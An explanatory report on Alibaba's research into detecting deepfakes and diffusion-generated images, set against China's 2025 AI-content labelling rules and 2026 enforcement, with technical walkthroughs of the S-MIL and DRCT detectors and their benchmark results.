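# Alibaba's research on detecting deepfakes and AI-generated content

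## Alibaba's teams and the Chinese rules on labelling AI content

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording in which AI has replaced or imitated a real person's face or voice. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company that runs the shopping platform Taobao and develops the Qwen AI models, publish detectors, which are programs that examine the content itself, rather than a label, for signs that it was generated or altered with AI. Because the public uploads pictures and videos to its platforms, Alibaba must also follow Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, that require platforms to check uploads for signs of AI generation and tell viewers what they find. The research covers faces swapped into video, images from diffusion models (generators that start from noise and remove it step by step) and doctored documents. The rules cover all synthetic content, including text, but set no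 standard for how well a detector must work.

### Who does the work

Alibaba announced AAIG, its lab for AI governance and sustainability, on 13 July 2021. According to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021), the lab employed 120 researchers on subjects such as adversarial learning (training a model against inputs designed to mislead it) and the fairness of algorithms. The Hong Kong brokerage uSMART, relaying the same announcement in *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, includes punishing conduct that harms merchants and users among the lab's aims. The lab already had a product for spotting risky content, Green Net, with more than 10,000 corporate customers. Deepfakes are not among the research topics in that announcement.

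It is unclear who leads AAIG. uSMART's text names no director, and the GitHub page of Alibaba AAIG, which hosts code on making image recognition robust, shows no public members. Xue Hui seems a likely candidate, having presented Alibaba's governance work in public, but 环球网's news report *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023) describes Xue only as a researcher in Alibaba's security department and a member of its technology ethics committee. That committee is separate from AAIG. Alibaba Cloud describes it as a panel with seven outside experts under the then chief technology officer, Cheng Li.

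Alibaba Security handles fraud, content security and account protection on the company's platforms. Its work overlaps with AAIG's aims, but the launch announcement does not specify whether the lab is part of Alibaba Security or separate from it. A paper that lists only "Alibaba Group" as its authors' employer therefore cannot safely be credited to either.

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, is an affiliate of Alibaba, not a division, and does its own detection research. A detector from Ant is therefore not evidence of what Taobao runs. Regulators also treat the two companies' services as distinct. When the internet regulator picked twelve platforms to try out new video tags in 2026, it listed Taobao and Alipay separately (央视新闻, *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026).

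Alibaba's white papers on AI governance add little here. The company issued one in 2022 and a second, on governing generative AI, in December 2023 with the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024) reported a third, on large models, and a fourth followed in 2026 with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Press accounts credit all of them to Alibaba, not to AAIG. 环球网's account of the 2023 paper covers risks, ethics and medical uses but does not mention a detector, and the reporter 李 (2026) focused on the security of AI agents in the latest one. Some of the company's policy writing comes from its research institute, which has its own AI Governance Center. The center is easy to confuse with AAIG because the names are similar. The University of Hong Kong (2025) lists reports on generative AI governance among the works of the center's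 director, Hongyu Fu.

### Reading a label and examining the content

There are two ways to tell that a file is synthetic. One is to read a label attached by its maker or the generating tool. This is easy, and reliable if the label is accurate, but it fails when nobody attached a label or somebody removed it. The other is to examine the content for traces of generation. This doesn't require the maker's cooperation, but the result may be wrong.

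Suppose a platform tests a detector on 1,000 videos, of which 100 are deepfakes. The detector flags 90 of the deepfakes and 18 of the 900 genuine videos. Its recall, the share of deepfakes it catches, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine videos it wrongly flags, is 2%.

Those figures are less impressive when deepfakes are rare. If only 10 in every 1,000 uploads are deepfakes, the same detector catches 9 of them but also flags about 20 genuine videos, so more than two thirds of its warnings are false. A platform with millions of uploads has to care about the false-alarm rate at least as much as recall.

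Generalisation is how well a detector works on fakes made by tools whose output was not in its training data. If the detector in the example caught 90 of 100 fakes from a familiar face-swapping program but only 55 of 100 from a new one, it would generalise poorly.

### The rules

Chinese law uses the term "deep synthesis" for using algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Since January 2023, the deep synthesis provisions have required a conspicuous label where such a service might confuse or mislead the public. Two 2025 documents, which both took effect on 1 September that year, added details to this requirement.

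China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with three other agencies on 14 March 2025. The measures assign the labelling duties. The Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), comes with the regulator's answers to questions from the press. The form of the labels is set by a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, issued on 28 February 2025 as 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025).

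Companies that offer generators must attach two kinds of label. An explicit label is a notice that people can see or hear. On a picture, it must appear at an edge or corner, in characters whose height is at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. On a video, it must appear in the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds. For audio, the standard allows the Morse code rhythm for "AI" (short-long, short-short) in place of spoken words. The standard lists face swapping among the typical uses that require an explicit label when the result could mislead people.

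An implicit label is a machine-readable record in the file's data. The standard prescribes a metadata field named "AIGC", which holds the content's status, the name or code of the company that generated it, a serial number, and the same details for the platform that distributes it. A screenshot does not preserve this metadata. A digital watermark embedded in the image would be harder to lose, but the measures only encourage watermarks. The regulator explained that they remained technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The metadata field also has room for an optional digital signature to protect the label from tampering. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so, but this ban is unlikely to deter someone intent on fraud.

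It is not known whether Alibaba helped draft the standard. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, and the market regulator finalised it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The standard's foreword names only the central cyberspace office and lists no drafting companies.

### What a platform must do with an upload

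Article 6 of the measures sets out how a distributing platform must check content. The platform first looks for an implicit label in the metadata. If it finds none, it relies on the uploader's declaration. If the uploader has declared nothing, the result depends on whether the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation. The wording of the notice beside the content and the code in the metadata differ for each finding.

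| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers | Metadata code |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label stating that the content is synthetic | It *is* AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the user | It *may be* AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but an explicit label or other traces of generation | It is *suspected* to be AI-generated | 3 |

The platform must also write its own name or code and a content number into the file. It must give uploaders a labelling function and remind them to use it.

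Only the search for "other traces of generation" needs a detector. A program can read metadata or a declaration directly, and spotting a visible "AI-generated" caption mostly means reading text in an image. These checks miss an unlabelled deepfake that the uploader doesn't declare, which is the case that matters most for fraud. The article requires platforms to verify the metadata, but for traces of generation it sets out only what follows once a platform has detected them. It prescribes no detection method, minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate.

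It also leaves a small gap when a file moves between platforms. Suppose one platform suspects that a video is AI-generated and writes a 3 into its metadata, and someone then uploads the file to another platform. The second platform finds an implicit label, but the label does not clearly state that the video is AI-generated, so none of the three cases in Article 6 quite fits.

"Suspected" is a sensible word for a detector's output, since the detector may be wrong. Platforms have gone further than a notice. 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), carrying a state television report of 11 November, describes a case before the Beijing Internet Court. An unnamed platform had judged a user's short written answer to be unlabelled AI content, hidden it and barred the user from posting for a day. The user insisted on having written the answer and sued after an appeal to the platform failed.

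The platform told the court that a machine and then a human reviewer had identified the text as AI-generated, and that trade secrecy excused it from explaining how. The judges accepted that the platform could review content under its contract with users but held that it needed a reasonable basis for the result. They did not expect a user who had quickly written a short answer to produce drafts. The platform controlled the algorithm and therefore had to explain it in terms a user could understand. It lost and had to restore the answer and delete the record of the violation. The case concerned text, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a detector that flags a genuine photograph, so a neural network's score alone may not be enough to defend a penalty.

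### Enforcement in 2026

The measures were still in force when state television reported that case in November 2026, but enforcement had increased during the year. The regulator disclosed its first major action on 12 February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*, 2026). It had ordered platforms to remove over 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels (Li, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, 2026). In April it acted against companies that make AI tools, flagging three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). The penalties included warnings and orders to fix the problem (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

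Since May, anyone posting a short video has been required to first choose one of six tags, including "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed". When 央视新闻 reporters tested the twelve pilot platforms in early June, ten enforced the choice, including Taobao and Alipay. JD.com and Baidu's publishing platform accepted videos without a tag.

Making tags compulsory strengthens the user's declaration but does not guarantee that it is true. By 10 July platforms had corrected or added tags about 1.275 million times and removed some 241,000 videos, according to 中国网's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). These totals cover all the tags, so the share that involved AI is unknown. An opinion piece, 中国网's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), says platforms have been ordered to build detection models, which goes further than the text of Article 6. This claim comes from a commentator, not the official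 notice, though it fits the direction of enforcement.

The regulator also ran a wider campaign against misuse of AI, with poor labelling among its first targets. Its July report, 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), commends Alibaba for better matching of digital fingerprints and better keyword blocking. Fingerprints find copies of material a company has already identified, and keyword filters match words, so neither can determine whether a new video is a deepfake. The September report, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes work closer to deepfake detection. It lists Taobao among ten platforms that improved their recognition models and enlarged their libraries of faces, voices and known violations, but does not separate what each one did. This second phase removed over 5.61 million items. Recall and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from these totals, because nobody has published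 how many fakes the platforms missed or how many genuine items they took down.

### Correct labels on deceptive videos

In October the commentator 张 (2026) argued in the newspaper Workers' Daily, in *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, that a platform can comply fully with Article 6 and still host a fraud. The main example was "Xiaohai", a digital human presented as a poor boy from a single-parent home, who wept on camera in batches of short videos. The accounts had labelled the videos as AI-generated, but older viewers still bought goods to help him, and some travelled alone by train to visit. The same month, an actor complained that an account had used AI to copy the actor's face and voice to sell products. 张 concluded that the label had come to work like a pass that makes deception compliant.

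Part of this complaint is about the design of the notices, which were small. Some viewers missed them or did not know what "AI-generated" meant, and bigger, plainer notices might help. Redesign would not fix the rest, because a label shows only how a video was made, not whether its story is true. Even a perfect detector of AI generation would have missed the offenders that the regulator named in July. They had staged scenes of hardship and family quarrels, and the regulator's notice does not mention AI in any of those cases.

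Labels can still do some good. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner who posted an unlabelled AI clip of a "new Maybach" shortly before the rules took effect. Old friends rang to ask for loans. Wang thought nobody would have believed the clip a month later, with a label on it. This is one man's guess about a joke among acquaintances, which is a much easier case for labelling than that of a seller who has created a character to win a stranger's sympathy.

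张 wants platforms to check who really operates an account and whether labelled content is truthful. Regulators have moved in the same direction with a two-month campaign against false personas, which covers people posing as the needy and AI imitations of public figures. The face and voice libraries in the September report suit this purpose better than a detector of AI generation, because they help establish whom a video imitates. 李 (2026) reported in *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* that the broadcasting regulator requires labels on television and online programmes, as well as human review of key production stages and the finished work.

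The Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on 7 September that prohibit creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of another person without their consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Victims who face serious and irreversible harm can ask for an injunction before the case is decided, and an AI provider can be liable for infringing output if it ignores notice of it.

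## Detecting swapped faces in video

In 2020, Xiaodan Li and colleagues at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *Sharp Multiple Instance Learning for DeepFake Video Detection*, which addresses fake videos that still contain genuine faces. A forger might swap one person's face in a group, or alter a speaker's face for only a few seconds. Training data often has just one label for each video, so a detector must learn without labels showing which faces are fake.

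Detectors typically estimate the chance that each face in each frame is fake, as a score between 0 and 1. A further step then combines these scores into one verdict on the video. If three faces score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.37, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so averaging misses the fake.

Taking the maximum gives 0.9 and catches it, but a single mistake is enough to get a genuine video labelled fake. If a detector wrongly puts 2% of genuine faces above the cut-off, and its errors are independent, a genuine clip with 30 faces has a 45% chance of a false alarm. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of faces.

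### How S-MIL combines the scores

Multiple instance learning trains a model on labels that apply to groups, not to their individual members. Here each video is a group of faces, and it counts as fake if at least one of them is. Li's team called their version sharp multiple instance learning, or S-MIL.

S-MIL first finds and crops the faces in a sample of frames, and a neural network turns each crop into a list of numbers called features. It then compares the features of neighbouring frames, because software that alters each frame separately can leave small jumps between them. Finally, it gives each face a learned weight and combines the faces into one probability that the video is fake.

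The older formula for that last step is

p = 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the score of face j and ∏ means multiplying over all the faces. If the faces were independent, this would be the chance that at least one of them is fake. The example gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.92, which looks like a good answer. However, small doubts add up. Thirty genuine faces that each score 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.96.

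A high score for one face also weakens training on the others. The effect of one face's score on p is the product of (1 − pₖ) over all the *other* faces. For the first face in the example, that product is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, but it drops to 0.009 if the third face's score rises to 0.99. With almost no training signal left for the other faces, the network can stop learning from subtle fakes once it has found an obvious one in the same video.

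S-MIL uses a different formula:

p = 1 / (1 + ∏(1/pⱼ − 1)^αⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the weight of face j. Expressed as odds that the face is fake, a score of 0.1 is 1 to 9 and a score of 0.9 is 9 to 1. S-MIL raises each face's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

| Rule | Video score for faces at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.37 |
| Maximum | 0.90 |
| Older formula | 0.92 |
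| S-MIL formula, every weight 1 | 0.10 |
| S-MIL formula, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.79 |

Without weights, the new formula does worse than averaging on this video because two of the three faces are genuine. The benefit comes entirely from the network learning to give the fake face more weight.

The same is true of the training signal. Under the standard loss for a fake video, S-MIL pushes the raw score of each face (the number before conversion to a probability) towards "fake" in proportion to αⱼ(1 − p). This push no longer vanishes just because another face has a high score, though it shrinks as the whole video's score, p, approaches 1. But some of those faces are genuine, and their scores should not be pushed towards "fake". In *Learning Unified Video and Image Representation for Video Face Forgery Detection*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a detector that averages the raw scores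 of T frames, which is the S-MIL formula with every weight equal to 1/T. Every frame of a partly forged video then gets the same push towards "fake", including the real ones. S-MIL's weights can reduce this error, but the network has to learn them from the same coarse labels.

### Results on familiar data

To test the method, the Alibaba team built a dataset called FFPMS. They started from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 altered ones, and mixed genuine frames into the fake videos. FFPMS has labels for individual frames as well as whole videos, so the team could test detection at both levels.

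FaceForensics++ uses four manipulation methods, one of which is called DeepFakes. On the DeepFakes subset of FFPMS, S-MIL classified 90.7% of videos correctly, compared with 80.4% for averaging and 85.4% for taking the maximum. This is good evidence that the weighting helps when fake frames are scattered among real ones, but weaker evidence that it helps with crowds, because FaceForensics++ videos show one face at a time.

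The gain disappeared on two other datasets. On DFDC, which Facebook released for its detection challenge, S-MIL tied with a competing method at 85.1%. On Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity face swaps, it scored 98.8% while a competitor reached 99.4%. This is probably to be expected, because when a forger has swapped the face throughout a video, most of the scores agree and a simple average works well.

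### Results on unfamiliar data

Later researchers mostly report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine one. On a scale of 0 to 100, random guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

Some listings give S-MIL an AUC of 0.563 on Celeb-DF, which seems inconsistent with its 98.8% accuracy. The figure comes from *Spatial-Phase Shallow Learning*, which compares detectors trained only on FaceForensics++. S-MIL's AUC was 96.8% on that dataset but 56.3% on Celeb-DF, so it generalised very poorly. An ordinary image classifier trained on heavily compressed video scored 65.5% on Celeb-DF. The comparison takes some of its figures from earlier work, so the results may not be strictly comparable. It is unlikely to be biased against S-MIL, though, because four of S-MIL's Alibaba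 authors also worked on the new paper.

Their new detector, SPSL, reached an AUC of 76.9 on Celeb-DF. It exploits the way face generators enlarge small images, a step that leaves regular traces in the image's frequencies. SPSL gives the network the phase spectrum, which records how the wave patterns that make up an image line up. It also removes many of the network's layers so that it focuses on fine texture rather than the whole face. In a separate test on high-quality video, adding both changes to a standard network raised its AUC on Celeb-DF from 60.0 to 72.4. The paper acknowledges that performance may drop on forgeries made without the enlarging step.

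A second outside test was closer to S-MIL's intended use. In *Face Forensics in the Wild*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of 10,000 real and 10,000 fake videos. The videos have about three faces per frame, and only some of the faces in the fake videos are swapped. S-MIL was trained on this dataset with whole-video labels, but it still classified only 59.8% of test videos correctly, with an AUC of 61.2.

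Zhou and colleagues also used multiple instance learning, but reached 69.4% and 70.9%. Their method follows each person through the video and classifies the whole track, using both short and long time scales. It also penalises the network for spreading its attention over many people. S-MIL still beat the ordinary image classifier, which got 54.1% despite having a label for every face, so the results support learning from coarse labels more than they support S-MIL in particular.

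In *Seeing Through Deepfakes*, Hu, Fan and Sim (2025) found that most current methods still struggle when a video shows several faces. They studied how people spot the fake face and built a detector around the cues people used, such as whether gazes line up and whether a face suits its body. The detector improved average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on familiar datasets.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of labels for individual frames. They train on labelled still images alongside the videos, and report that 10,000 such images are enough for a significant improvement. Forgers can also alter only part of a face. *RLDF* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this case, and existing detectors fail on it. On their own, none of the eight face-swapping tools used to build it can alter just part of a face, which may be why earlier datasets neglected the problem.

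### Face detectors in 2025 and 2026

Both detectors and fakes have improved since S-MIL. In *Celeb-DF++*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended Celeb-DF from one forgery method to 22. The additions include face reenactment, in which one person's movements drive another's face, and talking faces generated from audio. They tested 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The average video-level AUC was 80.9 on Celeb-DF and 73.8 on Celeb-DF++.

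SPSL, a five-year-old method, fell from 79.9 to 74.4, which is slightly above average. Some newer detectors started higher but dropped more. Forensics Adapter, published in 2025, fell from 95.7 to 75.1, so much of its apparent lead was specific to the older fakes. Effort, from the same year, did best at 85.1.

Even Effort had trouble detecting one kind of forgery when trained on another. When the team trained it on Celeb-DF's original face swaps, it scored at least 92 on every other face-swapping tool, but only 54.6 on talking faces made with EchoMimic and 48.8 on those made with SadTalker. Heavier video compression, like that on social media, lowered its average across all the methods from 84.4 to 79.2.

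Videos generated from scratch are even harder to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video generators, including Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and Wan 2.6. They ran nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, and this table includes four of them.

| Detector | AUC on Celeb-DF++ | AUC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|
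| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 |
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 |

GenD-PE's 69.7 was the best result of the nine. In a face swap, a detector can look for the join between the synthetic face and the real scene, but in these clips the whole scene is synthetic, so there may be no join.

Scores also varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text prompts, while GenD-PE, the better detector overall, scored 58.6 on the same clips. On Wan 2.6 clips, GenD-PE scored 88.3 and Effort scored 29.0, which means Effort usually rated the fake video as more genuine than the real one.

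People did little better. In 232 sessions, volunteers watching silent five-second clips recognised 76.0% of the real videos and 52.6% of the fakes. But detectors and people seem to rely on different cues. Volunteers identified only 25.2% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 produced from a real opening frame, while three of the detectors scored around 80 or above on them.

Old training data explains much of the failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from Tencent's HunyuanVideo, its average AUC rose from 76.0 to 82.3, and it reached at least 93 on three of the four commercial generators. But training on Wan 2.2 barely changed the average and did not improve detection of the later Wan 2.6, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered the average. A company therefore can't assume that access to its own generator will let it build a good detector for the next version.

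*FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors specialised in faces perform much worse on general video, while those that excel on general video score only around 50 on faces. A platform would probably need both kinds. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises an earlier test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

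### The Inclusion 2024 challenge

Ant Group led the largest detection contest linked to Alibaba, and Alibaba Cloud was one of many other organisers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge*, report 1,500 teams and about 5,000 valid submissions. The contest had one track for images and another for video with sound. The test set included types of forgery absent from the training data, so entrants could not win simply by memorising the traces of known tools.

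The contest's dataset, MultiFF, contains fakes from more than 50 generation methods. According to one entrant's paper, *Data-Driven Deepfake Image Detection Method* (2025), the fakes include face swaps, fully synthetic faces, automated Photoshop edits and images designed to fool a detector. Ant based the dataset on its technical specifications for detecting fake faces in financial services, so it may be better suited to identity checks in a payment app than to videos people post on a shopping platform.

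Ant Digital Technologies' *2024 Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) reports that a team from Hong Kong and Macau led by Wu Haiwei won the image track with what the company calls an accuracy of 97.038%. Tang Yongwei, competing alone, won the audio and video track with algorithms that the company praises for identifying manipulated audio, so the result is weak evidence of how well they detect swapped faces.

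The MultiFF image winner's AUC was about 0.98, far above the results on DF26, but the two are not comparable. MultiFF entrants had training data from the same organisers, even if some forgery types were new, whereas the DF26 detectors were trained only on FaceForensics++.

A detector with a high AUC can also miss many fakes when false alarms must be rare. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading entries had low recall, meaning they caught a small share of the fakes, when the organisers allowed very few false alarms. For example, suppose a detector ranks 2% of genuine images above every fake and the other 98% below every fake. Its AUC is 0.98, but a platform that can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1% would have to set the cut-off so high that the detector caught no fakes.

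## Detecting images made by diffusion models

A wholly generated picture has no swapped face to find, so a detector has to rely on faint traces that the diffusion model leaves throughout the image. These traces vary between generators, which makes it hard for a detector to generalise.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *DRCT*, tried to reduce this problem with a new way of training detectors. They used a diffusion model to make near-perfect copies of real photographs, then trained the detector to classify the copies as fake. Three of the four authors worked at Alibaba Group and the fourth at Sun Yat-sen University. The paper does not specify which part of Alibaba.

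### Reconstruction error as a signal

An earlier detector, DIRE, also reconstructs images, but it does so while checking them. As Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) explain in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, it runs a diffusion model backwards to find the noise that corresponds to an image, then runs the model forwards to turn that noise back into a picture. The signal is the difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel:

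DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

Here x is the image, I is the backward process and R is the forward one. A diffusion model can only produce images within its own range. A generated image is already in that range, so its reconstruction should be almost identical to it. A real photograph may lie slightly outside the range, in which case the reconstruction will differ more. DIRE passes the differences to an ordinary image classifier, which classifies the image as real or generated.

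DIRE is slow because it runs a diffusion model on every image. It also generalised poorly when Chen and colleagues retrained it on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, part of a family of openly available generators. It correctly classified 99.9% of test images for that version but only 53.8% for the later SDXL. Wang and colleagues had reported good results on unfamiliar generators, so how well it generalises may depend on the training setup.

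### How DRCT trains a detector

DRCT (diffusion reconstruction contrastive training) needs the diffusion model only during training. Stable Diffusion's encoder first compresses a photograph into a smaller array of numbers, x₀. The next step mixes in random noise, ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The value ᾱₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises, so the picture gradually fades into noise. The model then removes the noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result back into a full-size image. This image looks almost identical to the photograph but contains traces left by the model.

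These copies make good training examples because they are hard to distinguish from the original photographs. An ordinary fake may differ from the real photographs in subject, lighting or style, and a network can learn those differences instead of the traces. A photograph and its copy show the same scene, so they differ almost only in the traces. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a detector able to tell these apart should also catch fakes that are more obvious.

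The training set contains real photographs, generated images, and copies of both. Only the original photographs count as real.

A contrastive loss then controls how the network arranges these images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the loss depends on the distance D between the features of two images:

L_con = (1/N) Σ [Y · D² + (1 − Y) · max(0, m − D)²]

N is the number of pairs. Y is 1 if both images in a pair are real or both are fake, and 0 otherwise. The margin, m, is 1.0. If a photograph and its copy are 0.4 apart, the penalty is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, and it falls to zero once they are at least 1 apart. Two fakes that are 0.4 apart incur a penalty of 0.4², or 0.16, which falls to zero only when their features are identical. Training therefore moves a photograph away from its own copy and moves fakes closer together, even if one shows a bear and the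 other a toaster.

The total loss combines this with cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability:

L = λ · L_con + (1 − λ) · L_ce

With λ at 0.3, the contrastive loss has a weight of 30% and cross-entropy 70%.

### Results on the team's own dataset

The team built a dataset called DRCT-2M, with 16 types of generated image and about 120,000 images of each type. The real photographs and the captions used as prompts come from the public dataset MSCOCO. Ten types come from text-to-image models, three come from ControlNet, which makes a generated picture follow the outlines of an existing one, and three are reconstructed copies of photographs. All 16 come from Stable Diffusion or close relatives, so the average across them is weak evidence of how well a detector works on unrelated generators.

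Chen and colleagues applied DRCT to two existing networks, ConvNeXt and UnivFD. They retrained all of ConvNeXt, a general image-recognition network. UnivFD uses a large pretrained model, CLIP, and trains only the final layer.

A ConvNeXt detector trained on MSCOCO photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images averaged 79.1% accuracy on DRCT-2M. Adding DRCT with Stable Diffusion 1 as the reconstruction model raised this to 90.8%, and the version using Stable Diffusion 2 reached 96.6%. The paper attributes the further gain to a better reconstruction model, but that version was also trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 2 instead of 1.4, so either change or both could explain the improvement.

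The reconstructed copies also inflate the improvement. Plain ConvNeXt scored between 50% and 62% on those three types, while DRCT had trained on images of this kind. Without those three types, plain ConvNeXt averages 84.8%, and the two DRCT versions average 90.9% and 97.0%. The first version's gain shrinks from 11.7 percentage points to 6.2.

GenImage, another team's dataset of images from eight generators, is a fairer test. Training with DRCT on its Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset raised UnivFD's average from 79.5% to 89.5% and ConvNeXt's from 75.0% to 82.1%. Nearly all of UnivFD's gain came from generators unlike Stable Diffusion, which is the kind of improvement DRCT is designed to produce.

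Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DRCT helps less with GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older type of generator. On BigGAN, the one GAN in GenImage, ConvNeXt's score rose only from 50.0% to 58.8%. But UnivFD's rose from 57.7% to 81.7%, its largest gain on any of the eight generators, so the limitation seems to depend on the network. The team did not test images that AI had only partly generated.

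### High recall and hidden false alarms

The dataset's "Wild" part contains about 137,000 images that the team collected from Midjourney and from seven models shared on the website Civitai. UnivFD with DRCT and Stable Diffusion 2 averaged 96.9% on these images, compared with 63.6% for UnivFD alone. The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but they are recall, because the Wild part contains only generated images. This is also why DIRE could score as low as 1.6% on Midjourney images.

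The 96.9% therefore doesn't measure false alarms, but their rate can be calculated from the paper's other results. On one DRCT-2M subset, the same detector had an accuracy of 94.45% and missed 2.58% of the generated images. If the test used equal numbers of real and generated images, the detector must have wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the real ones. The other subsets imply the same rate. For plain UnivFD, the rate was about 0.9%.

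Some of DRCT's extra recall with UnivFD thus came from a greater tendency to label images as fake. ConvNeXt with DRCT and Stable Diffusion 2 looks like a better choice for a platform because its implied false-alarm rate was only about 0.2%, though its recall on the Wild part was slightly lower, at 93.2%.

Recall also varied with the subject of the image. A ConvNeXt version detected every SDXL image of a toaster but only 25% of those showing apples and 33% of those showing baseball gloves. These percentages match simple fractions (1/4 and 1/3), which suggests small samples, so the ranking of subjects may not be reliable.

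### Which parts of DRCT help

To measure each part's contribution, the team trained ConvNeXt on DRCT-2M photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested it on GenImage.

| Training | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and generated images | 68.98% | – |
| Photographs and their copies | 73.53% | 4.55 |
| Generated images added back | 76.03% | 2.50 |
| Copies of generated images added | 76.99% | 0.96 |
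| Contrastive loss added | 83.53% | 6.54 |

The paper's text gives the first gain as 6.55 points. That appears to be a typing error, since 4.55 matches both the averages and the total gain of 14.55.

Training on copies of photographs worked better than training on ordinary generated images, even though every test fake was an ordinary generated image. This supports the team's idea about hard examples. The contrastive loss contributed even more, but its benefit was sensitive to the settings. With a margin of 2.0 instead of 1.0, accuracy was 77.4%, barely better than without the loss. The team chose its default settings by comparing results on GenImage itself, so 83.5% is probably a little high.

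### Retests on newer generators

Other researchers have roughly reproduced the original result. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 90.4% for DRCT on DRCT-2M. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of real images accepted as real, so random guessing scores 50%. DRCT scored 73.0% on Synthbuster, another set of diffusion images.

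Images from newer generators are much harder to detect. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors using the weights their creators released. The table compares DRCT's recall with that of DINO-Det, a newer detector built on the very large vision model DINOv3-7B.

| Generator | DRCT recall | DINO-Det recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 29% | 74% |
| FLUX.1 | 22% | 87% |
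| FLUX.2 | 28% | 51% |
| Z-Image | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen-Image | 30% | 59% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-Image 2 | 22% | 54% |

DRCT also wrongly flagged about 15% of real images, compared with about 6% for DINO-Det. Flagging 15% of all images at random would catch 15% of the fakes, so DRCT's 22% detection rate on GPT-Image 2 is not much better than chance. DRCT missed 70% of the images from Qwen-Image, Alibaba's generator.

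Old training data only partly explains the detectors' low accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues retrained them on Qwen-Image output, DRCT's average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 69.2%. UnivFD without DRCT rose from 49.8% to 79.0%, and the newer detector LTD reached 92.8%. Light JPEG compression then reduced the retrained DRCT's accuracy to 60.7%. In the original paper, ConvNeXt with DRCT withstood compression well, but those tests used images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.

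*REALIS* (2026) also reports a benefit from fresh training data. Tuning DRCT on the REALIS dataset raised its AUC on a set called Expert from 65.6 to 82.6. On distorted versions of those images, the AUC rose from 53.5 to 68.5, which is still weak.

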